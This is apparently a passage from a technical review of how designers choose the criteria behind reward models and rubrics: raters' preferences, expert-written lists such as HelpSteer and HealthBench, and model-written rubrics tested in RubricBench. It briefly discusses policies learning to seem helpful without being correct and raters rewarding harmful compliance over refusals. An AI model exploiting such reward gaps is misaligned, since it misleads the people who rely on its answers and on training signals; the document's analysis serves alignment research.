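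A feature that predicts raters' choices does not necessarily belong on the list. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters disliked irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism. People who had asked for help with an outfit or a website received advice about renting clothes or choosing a green web host. A criterion against mentioning sustainability would penalise good answers to questions about it.

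### When both answers are alike

Raters' choices can reveal preferences only about qualities that differ between the answers they compare. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the qualities on which a dataset's paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the qualities that predict which answer raters chose. If a feature's value z is zero in every pair, βz is zero whatever the coefficient β is. Every value of β then fits the choices equally well, so we can't tell from the data how much raters care about that quality.

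Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies for raters to compare, their choices can't reveal this difference in preference, however many raters there are.

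The researchers found that this happens often. They sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets had any answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% had any that leaned towards "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. Yet in their survey of 15,000 people across five countries, substantial numbers preferred such answers. Sampling more randomly didn't reliably help, but asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

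The same team used this technique to collect Community Alignment, and the technique changes what raters can express. Movva and colleagues found that the dataset's paired answers differed mostly in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. PRISM gave raters the same instructions but sampled its answers independently from 21 models, and its pairs differed more in style, tone and willingness to answer. But forced variety probably also caused the irrelevant advice about sustainability, because the model had to express different values even when the prompt was about clothes.

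Finding the measurable preferences requires no labels, since the first two steps of the method use only the answers. So a designer can check whether the pairs differ on a quality before paying anyone to compare them, and write new answers if they don't.

### The reasons people give

Comments seem to avoid some of these problems because a rater can complain about a fault that both answers share, although people don't always know why they chose as they did. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the explanations that raters had written for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

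The gap shows that the features capture something raters recognise, since the method didn't use the explanations. But about 40% of the explanations matched none of the active features. The features may have missed the real reason, or the rater may have given a brief, vague or mistaken one, and the comparison can't show which. The matching also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a list counted as agreeing with a feature for avoiding lists.

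*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives more direct experimental evidence that stated reasons can be unreliable. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed their rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

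Some participants' justifications still matched their original choice, so the swap did not completely hide the real reason. Many may also have had only a weak preference, as their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56.1% of the time. Still, the result means that RLBFF's quotation check can establish that a rater wrote a reason, but not that the reason influenced the rater's judgement. This matters less when the comment identifies a real fault, because a factual error is worth recording whether or not it influenced anyone.

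Comments and choices have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to collect both. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 raters choose between research reports and give their main reason in one to three sentences, with at least three raters per pair. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models condense people's stated reasons into a few named dimensions and score the options on each. A preference model can then learn from people's choices how much each dimension counts, which tests whether the dimensions drawn from the comments predict those choices.

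### Raters who want opposite things

A list drawn from one group of raters may be wrong for another. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and several features that raters favoured in one dataset counted against an answer in another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature. Reddit users favoured comments that stressed harms and drawbacks, but Community Alignment's raters did not.

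The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, and the winning answer was often the one with harmful or sexual content.

These contrasts don't prove that the groups hold different values, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in who or what wrote the answers. The same person might enjoy a joke on Reddit but not from an assistant. Evidence from within a single dataset is stronger. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did much worse overall than answers in lists, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements between raters to length, format, personal taste and the handling of refusals.

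Pooling raters who disagree can remove a quality from the list. If half the raters want paragraphs and the other half want lists just as strongly, a regression on all their choices gives a coefficient near zero. Format then looks unimportant, although every rater cares about it. A designer can avoid this by fitting the regression separately for each group, or for each person when there is enough data. Movva and colleagues fitted only the preference between paragraphs and lists separately for each person, and predictions improved slightly, by about one point of AUC with 16 conversations per rater. They chose formatting because adapting it to each user carries little risk, unlike adapting an assistant's politics.

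Refusals need different treatment, since few developers would want to give users harmful content just because users voted for it. A reward model trained on the LMArena data scored 8.9% on the safety section of a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the test. The method found those pairs automatically, but the researchers had to decide that the raters had chosen wrongly.

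## Having experts and designers write the list

Designers can write the list of qualities before anyone rates an answer, instead of correcting raters' choices afterwards. Several widely used lists began this way. Some come with an explanation of each item, and others with no reason for the selection.

### Five attributes for every answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 raters in the United States score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers chose these attributes to expose the factual errors, incoherence, oversimplification and wordiness they had noticed in models they trained on an older dataset, Open Assistant. They also drew on lists for narrower tasks, such as accuracy, coverage and coherence for summaries. They rejected two of Open Assistant's own attributes, creativity and humour,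 because these help in a story but not in sorting text into categories.

The researchers considered correctness and coherence essential for users to trust an answer to any kind of request. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that raters favour longer answers. The last two reasons concern what people like, which may not be what makes an answer good, and another designer might treat both preferences as biases to remove. The researchers call their list "not exhaustive".

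The rating guidelines don't mention expressed uncertainty, so a lucky guess can get full marks for correctness even if the answer states it as fact. None of the five attributes covers harm either. The researchers treat safety as a separate objective, which they thought other studies had already defined well.

To test the list, they retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one attribute each time. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10, fell from 7.54 to between 6.92 and 7.17. Removing correctness lowered the score most. This supports keeping all five attributes, but it can't show whether a sixth would have helped.

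### Counting one quality twice

Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, which the researchers present as a comprehensive account of helpfulness. But correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add almost nothing to the prediction.

The definitions partly explain the overlap. Under the guidelines, a correct answer must be free of mistakes and cover everything the user asked for, which is close to what most people mean by helpful. The halo effect may also contribute, since the same rater gave an answer all five of its scores.

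*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes but used stronger models to write the answers and at least three raters to score each one. The table compares the two datasets. An agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the weights are those of the reward used to train policies.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 | Weight in the reward |
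|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0 |

The researchers picked these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Coherence affects the reward less than its 24% share of the total weight suggests. Helpfulness and correctness ratings tend to rise together, so an answer rated one point higher for correctness is typically rated about 0.94 points higher for helpfulness and gains about 1.4 points of reward in total. Coherence ratings also vary only half as much as the other two. Across the dataset, the usual variation in helpfulness and correctness combined changes the reward about six times as much as the usual variation in coherence.

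A designer may want correctness to dominate, and arguably it should, but someone reading the weights would not guess how much it does. Checking the correlations between attributes before setting the weights would let the designer decide deliberately how much correctness should dominate, and then merge two overlapping attributes or reduce their weights if needed.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness in existing answers may also weaken during training, if the policy learns to produce answers that seem helpful without being correct. After training on this reward, one policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the correlation weakened, but it shows that a large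 weight on correctness doesn't guarantee a better score on a test of truthfulness.

Fixed lists can also go out of date. Average coherence rose from 3.30 out of 4 in the first dataset to 3.64 in the second. With few incoherent answers left, coherence became a weaker predictor of which answers people found helpful.

Verbosity and complexity are scored but have no weight in the reward. The researchers argue that a model trained to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse length with quality. A designer can therefore list a quality to keep it from influencing the reward.

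### An item for honesty

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score about 256,000 answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They split the overall judgement into these four aspects to make rating less ambiguous, but to explain why they chose these four, they say little more than that all are important.

Unlike HelpSteer's list, this one covers uncertainty. Under its definition of honesty, a model should know what it knows and express uncertainty about the rest. The researchers assessed this with prompts that have reference answers, so that GPT-4 could check whether the expressed uncertainty fit the answer's accuracy. To vary the answers in this respect, they told some models to use phrases such as "I guess" or to state their confidence as a percentage.

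In the documentation for Argilla's version of the honesty item, the answer "4" to the question "How much is 2+2?" gets 5 out of 5 because it is correct and confident. The answer "and a car" gets 1 because it is wrong and shows no doubt. The item sensibly doesn't reward hedging for its own sake, since a policy could otherwise raise its score by doubting everything. But it can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess stated confidently. A confident falsehood can also lose points under both truthfulness and honesty, which again counts one fault twice.

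Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on GPT-4's single overall score. Averaged over four datasets, the first agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one dataset, and the list may not be the cause. GPT-4 scored the aspects with four answers side by side but gave overall scores one answer at a time, so it may have scored the aspects more consistently.

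Many developers discard the separate scores anyway. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a widely used version of the dataset reduces them to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per prompt. Whoever creates the pairs has to decide which answer to prefer when helpfulness and safety conflict, and a developer who downloads only the pairs may never notice the decision.

### Three kinds of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) listed faults rather than good qualities. Raters marked the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts. They also judged whether the whole answer left out needed information. A separate reward model then learned to detect each type of error.

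The researchers say they separated the errors because people find it hard to compare two long answers that each have several different faults. Raters also agreed more about the individual errors than about which answer was better overall, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. They don't explain why they chose these three types of error. The choice is reasonable for their task of answering factual questions from supplied passages, but it would leave out a good deal in medical or legal advice.

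Their instructions prevent one form of double counting. Raters don't check a passage for factual errors once they have marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the padded paracetamol answer, a rater who marked the false claim about swelling as irrelevant would not record that it was also false, so the ratings would not distinguish this dangerous claim from harmless padding.

### Lists made from other lists

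Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, pooled the scores in eight existing datasets to build ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attributes. Five came from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback (counting its overall score), and another five concern computer code. One measures whether an answer is safe, and the last three rate overall quality. The researchers explain why using several detailed scores helps, but the list depended on what other teams had already rated.

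The pooled list has near-duplicates. It includes two helpfulness scores, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept these scores separate because people had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback, using different instructions. This preserves information about how the judges differ, but again risks counting one quality twice.

ArmoRM reduces this risk by setting the weights separately for each prompt. A small network uses the prompt to assign each quality a share of the total weight, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The network learns these shares from preference pairs, so the designers supply the qualities and the raters' choices determine how much each one counts. It can't give any weight to a quality that none of the eight datasets measured.

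The researchers also found that most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. They corrected each score r by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score v:

r′ = r − λv

For each attribute, the researchers chose λ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. They used a rank-based correlation coefficient; with the ordinary one, λ would be the covariance of the attribute score r and the verbosity score v, divided by the variance of v. The correction doesn't remove correlations between other scores, such as the two helpfulness scores. It can also penalise useful detail, because the verbosity score doesn't distinguish detail from padding.

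Reusing old ratings saves money, but qualities left out of those ratings stay unmeasured. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaces each attribute's single score with a range of likely scores, but the method still needs datasets with ratings for each attribute. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tests policies on preferences that were absent from training, and takes these "unseen" preferences from ArmoRM's 19 attributes. Researchers were still using the HelpSteer and ArmoRM lists in 2026. *ORBIT* (2026) adjusts models' answers along three of HelpSteer's attributes, and *reward-lens* (2026) examines how ArmoRM arrives at its scores. A designer who adopts such a list is relying on what a few researchers in 2023 thought should be measured.

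### Rubrics written by physicians

Experts in a subject can write much more specific requirements, usually for one prompt at a time. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest medical example. It is a test rather than a reward, but its rubrics have the same form as those used in training.

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in a total of 60 countries. They wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria, most of which concern accuracy or completeness. The rest concern communication quality, context awareness or instruction-following.

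HealthBench's conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty. So HealthBench does name uncertainty, and more precisely than UltraFeedback does. It separates three cases. An answer should ask a question when more information from the user would settle the matter, admit the limits of medical knowledge when those limits cause the doubt, and avoid hedging when there is no real doubt.

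OpenAI identified 34 especially important criteria that recur across conversations, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and applied each one only where several physicians agreed that it fitted. It did not require this agreement for the thousands of other criteria, each specific to one conversation.

Physicians also judged whether answers met the 34 shared criteria, and OpenAI compared their judgments with those of its judge model, GPT-4.1. The model scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement with the physicians, where random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. It still scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes. These results suggest that physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when they agree that the criterion matters.

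Lawyers and financial professionals did similar work for PRBench, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025. The 182 experts wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, along with 19,356 criteria, nearly 18 per task. Other experts then reviewed the criteria. NVIDIA's ProfBench, released the same year, covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

### Safety rules from a developer's own staff

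A developer may also have its own employees write the requirements, particularly for safety. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* described such a system at OpenAI in 2024. The company's researchers were dissatisfied with how raters interpreted vague instructions. For requests involving self-harm, for example, raters had favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere.

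The researchers wrote a policy stating which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse briefly, and which, such as those about self-harm, call for a sympathetic refusal. They then broke the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it apologises or that it judges the user. A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the researchers add a weighted sum of these estimates to the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. The list therefore covers only behaviour for which the developer has definite requirements, and the rest is left to the reward model's overall judgement. Staff can also change a rule without collecting new ratings.

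The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. The test counts an answer as right if it follows OpenAI's own policy, so the result shows that the rules enforce that policy well, but it isn't evidence that the policy is right about which requests to refuse.

### What experts add and what they cost

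An expert can name a fault that most raters would miss. The pharmacist who noticed the false claim about paracetamol could turn that objection into a criterion, but a filter based on agreement between raters would discard it. Unlike a coefficient fitted to raters' choices, an expert's item can also come with reasons, which let others challenge or correct it.

However, writing rubrics this way takes many experts. PRBench's professionals produced about six tasks each, and HealthBench's physicians about 19 rubrics each. At HealthBench's rate, Gunjal and colleagues would have needed more than 1,000 physicians to write rubrics for their 20,000 medical prompts. A short list of attributes takes far less work to write, but every answer still needs a score. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters for 21,362 answers and excluded roughly half of their ratings.

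Experts also know mainly their own field. Physicians can say which symptoms require an ambulance, but they have no special authority on how much risk a patient should accept or how blunt an answer should be. Experts may also leave things out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people listing what mattered to them overlooked about half of it. The participants were not experts writing criteria, but one physician's rubric could have similar gaps. A second physician might fill some of them, and a patient might fill others. Physicians, lawyers and developers' staff who write these lists are all setting standards on behalf of users without consulting them.

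### Principles chosen by the public

Anthropic already trained its models with a constitution written by its own staff. In 2023, for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the company's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartial information and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while the company's more often described behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two scored about equally in language, mathematics and ratings of helpfulness, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering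 nine social categories, including disability.

This is one comparison between two models, and the standard tests could not detect every difference between the constitutions. The researchers also had considerable control. They moderated the statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles a model could use. They kept those with broad support across groups of participants who otherwise voted differently, so a principle that mattered a lot to one group but divided the public would have been left out.

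## Letting a language model propose the list, and how the three sources compare

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, at a small fraction of the cost of a physician's time. That makes it the obvious choice for a developer who needs rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts. The quality of the rubrics depends partly on what the developer gives the model besides the prompt.

### Criteria from the prompt alone

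Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) described an early version in *CARMO*. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe, and a reward model trained on data favouring lists may give a high score to a thin bulleted outline. With CARMO, a language model first writes criteria for the prompt, such as depth of explanation, and then scores the answer on each. The reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench.

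They also argue mathematically against fixed lists. For any finite set of criteria, one can construct a "true" measure of quality that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. But a list that a model writes for one prompt is finite too, so the same construction works against it. Another of their theorems shows that a reward using only relevant criteria has lower error than one that includes irrelevant ones. This assumes the model can tell which criteria are relevant, which only experiments can establish.

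### Giving the model more to work from

Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model reference answers, which can supply facts the model lacks, but a point missing from a reference answer may well be missing from the rubric too. Even experts' answers have gaps. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the physicians' answers in HealthBench do not score highly under HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics.

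*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) instead shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the task was to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The resulting rubric required a negative sentence that also kept the original meaning. The second requirement is easier to think of after seeing an answer that changed the meaning.

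As with Multi-Head ProbeRM, Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if a judge model using it picks the preferred answer. The dataset covers about 35,700 prompts, and they used it to train a smaller model to write rubrics from the prompt alone. Models produced much of the preference data. GPT-4 had scored the UltraFeedback answers, and reward models ranked many of the scientific and medical ones. The contrast between two answers, like a rater's choice between them, gives no information about a quality on which they are alike.

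A model can also learn from rubrics that people wrote for similar prompts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write rubrics for HealthBench conversations after reading the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar ones. The share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched none of theirs fell from 56% to 42%. However, the rubrics became more repetitive, because the model tended to reward an action in one criterion and penalise its absence in another. When the researchers scored physicians' answers with the physicians' rubrics and the model's, the rank correlation between the scores rose from 0.43 to 0.55, but only to 0.47 when the model had read randomly chosen examples.

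In one of their examples, a woman in labour at a rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Working from the prompt alone, the model wrote ten criteria, five of which gave negative points for good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. An answer that met all ten would score zero. Such errors may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the prompt alone, against 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. With retrieved examples, the model made this mistake in only one of 12 criteria. Neither of the model's lists included the physicians' penalty for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

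### The same judge with and without human criteria

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much accuracy a judge model loses by writing its own criteria. They took 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels from existing datasets, covering chat, instruction-following, science and mathematics, code, and safety. They chose pairs that were hard to judge. In some, the prompt had many requirements, including unstated ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. In others, the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long, or a correct conclusion might hide faulty reasoning.

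Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics from the prompts, without seeing the answers. Two people worked on each prompt independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. Each judge model then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

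| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing its own rubric helped every judge, but by less than seven points for all except DeepSeek-v3.2. The human rubric added another 22 to 28 points, so the judges could apply good criteria once they had them. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators also did worse with a model's rubrics, choosing correctly 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini and 92% of the time with the human rubrics.

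The gap varied with the kind of prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it was smallest for instruction-following, where accuracy was 74.2% with the model's rubric and 85.5% with the human one. It was largest for safety, at 25.3% and 91.3%. Across eight combinations of judge and prompting method, model-written rubrics led to the right choice on only 25.3% to 38.8% of safety pairs, well below guessing. There are only about 80 of these pairs, so the percentages are imprecise, but the small sample can't account for a gap this large.

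The models seem to have turned requests into checklists without assessing whether a response should fulfil them. For a request for explicit content about a real celebrity, the model's rubric required the requested details and had no criterion for refusing, so the answer that complied won. Similar failures occurred on harmless prompts, such as a savings question with no interest rate and an impossible request to convert every SQL query.

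### Missing criteria and surplus ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written criteria with the human ones. Five prompting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human one, a share the researchers call the "hallucination rate".

That name is too harsh. Two criteria count as a match only if they would accept and reject practically the same answers, so a sensible but broader criterion counts as unmatched. Long lists also guarantee a high figure. If the human rubric has five criteria and the model writes 15 distinct ones, at least ten of them (67%) will match nothing, even if the model finds all five. Three of the five methods averaged more than 13 criteria. Another language model rated separately how necessary each criterion was. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written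 ones in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements.

The low recall is more worrying because a missing criterion has no influence on the reward, while an extra one dilutes it. Generating more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made little difference either. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight.

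### Whether the gap holds up

Choosing hard pairs lowers accuracy without a good rubric, and it may also exaggerate the value of human-written rubrics, because a short list of core requirements should expose a polished answer that misses one. Ordinary pairs leave less for any rubric to correct, but model-written rubrics don't do well on them either. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks for reward models, where it averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

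Measuring recall against the human rubric raises a separate problem, since a good list could differ from it. Sun and colleagues provide evidence of this. They had a model propose criteria that distinguished the better answers from the worse ones in 36,591 preference pairs. Over several rounds, they added criteria for pairs the method still got wrong, ending with a bank of about 1,000. A small network selects six for each prompt and weights them. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to its 83.1% with the human rubrics. But on 26.8% of the benchmark's pairs, only one of the two lists led to the right answer.

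Much of the improvement came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, not far above the 59.0% that the judge reached with its own rubrics. A model that proposes reasonable criteria may therefore still need preference data to weight them.

The test also favoured this method, because its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the method could still have learned the habits of that dataset's raters. The method was still weaker on safety, scoring 83.8% against 92.5% with human rubrics. It could also miss whether an answer had done the task at all. When a user wanted a self-introduction polished, the selected criteria favoured a bulleted list of suggestions over the revised text.

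Later reruns with prompt-only rubrics have not closed the gap. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed since. The trained rubric writer from *OpenRubrics* reached 57.5% in a test by Tkachenko and colleagues, who counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10.

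Accuracy on such pairs is also an incomplete test of a list. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric writer whose criteria agreed less with experts' after further training. Yet its accuracy moved only from 52.7% to 52.3% on RubricBench's chat prompts and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction-following.

### Testing the draft on real answers

Although sampling more rubrics didn't help in RubricBench, a model can improve its draft if it has evidence of how the criteria behave. Tkachenko and colleagues begin by collecting answers to the prompt from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion, they calculate an "edge":

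edge = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the procedure keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge. To fill gaps, it borrows useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the prompt. It then has a model write a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric might overlook. A reviewer model, given only the prompt and this answer, lists the answer's defects, and any defect the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. A similar step looks for omissions in an answer designed to satisfy the whole rubric. Finally, the procedure deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could meet.

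The researchers tested the result by ranking eight answers per prompt under the model's rubric and under an expert's, then measuring the correlation between the rankings. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.359 for a first draft and 0.364 for the best of five drafts, which fits RubricBench's finding about sampling. It rose to 0.408 after one full round and 0.428 after two. The deliberately bad answers produced the largest single gain in the first round. The final rubrics still often rank answers differently from the experts' rubrics, and the method reached only 59.8% on RubricBench, again counting only pairs with clearly different scores.

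The edge is also biased in a way that matters for qualities designers tend to overlook. Using it assumes that a stronger model's answers are better in every respect that deserves a criterion. If the stronger model pads its answers more, or states its guesses more confidently, criteria for brevity or candour would have a negative edge, and the procedure would delete them as misleading.

### What happens in training

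Despite these gaps, training on model-written rubrics improves policies. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, over training on a judge model's direct ratings. Liu and colleagues used their trained judge to choose between answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those choices. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 when ArmoRM made the choices.

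Tkachenko and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then tested it on 500 others using the physicians' rubrics. Its score rose by 20.5%, ending 4.5% higher than the score of a model trained on rubrics from the best rival method. Physicians wrote the test criteria, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy its own rubric. But the researchers did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the missing criteria lowered its score.

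These gains are compatible with RubricBench's results. Early in training, a policy's answers to the same prompt may differ in obvious ways, so a rubric that catches obvious faults is useful. As the policy improves, the remaining differences become harder to judge, and choosing between its answers may become more like choosing between the pairs in RubricBench.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. They altered HealthBench answers and compared how the scores changed under physicians' rubrics and under rubrics from three models, including Claude Opus 5. Changes that lowered an answer's score under one kind of rubric also lowered it under the other, but changes that raised it under one did not reliably raise it under the other. A model-written rubric may therefore be more trustworthy for detecting that a policy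 has got worse than as a target for the policy to maximise.

The gap between human and model criteria may also be smaller in some areas. In *Writer-R1* (2026), three language models revised open-ended writing using either human-curated criteria or criteria from a small trained model. One model's revisions scored the same with both sets of criteria. The other two models' revisions scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher with the small model's criteria, on scores of about 0.8. But if Sadler is right about tacit knowledge, both lists could miss the same qualities, and we couldn't tell from such similar scores.

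### Choosing a source or combining them

Lists from raters, experts and language models tend to have different gaps, as the table shows.

| | From raters | From experts | From a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Raters, through comments or choices, though a model usually words the items | Specialists or the developer's own staff | The model, guided by its instructions and any examples |
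| Typical size | About 20 to 30 items for a whole dataset, though some methods keep 1,000 or more | Four or five attributes for every answer, or about 10 to 18 criteria per prompt | About 4 to 20 criteria per prompt, and sometimes nearly 30 |
| Cost | Thousands of comparisons or comments, which may already exist | Highest per prompt, when specialists write each rubric | Lowest, often only a few model calls per prompt |
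| What tends to be missing | Faults that few raters notice, and qualities on which the compared answers don't differ | Matters outside the experts' field, and errors they didn't anticipate | Unstated requirements, including when to refuse or question a request |
| How the gap shows | The list predicts choices well, but a specialist finds serious errors in high-scoring answers | Users or a second expert object to high-scoring answers for reasons that no criterion covers | The judge model picks the wrong answer with the model's rubric and the right one with a human's |

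Letting a model write the list alone is easiest to justify when the requirements are stated in the prompt, such as five bullet points with no brand names. Combining human and model work makes more sense when the important requirements are unstated but similar across prompts, because people can write them once and a model can adapt them. In RubricBench, CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, has a model expand broad criteria that people chose. But starting from human criteria doesn't guarantee better verdicts. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, CheckEval chose correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a method that didn't start from them. Designers who already have expert rubrics for similar prompts can retrieve criteria from them instead, then merge the duplicates.

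*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in more detail for financial research, where the right figures change with each company report. Experts write general guidance on matters such as what counts as evidence. Models use this guidance to draft criteria for 200 recurring tasks, and experts screen the drafts. For each new question, one model researches the expected figures and a model from a different family checks them. If the rubric still fails the checks, the system refers it to a person. Analysts preferred the resulting rubrics in a blind review, although these analysts were in-house.

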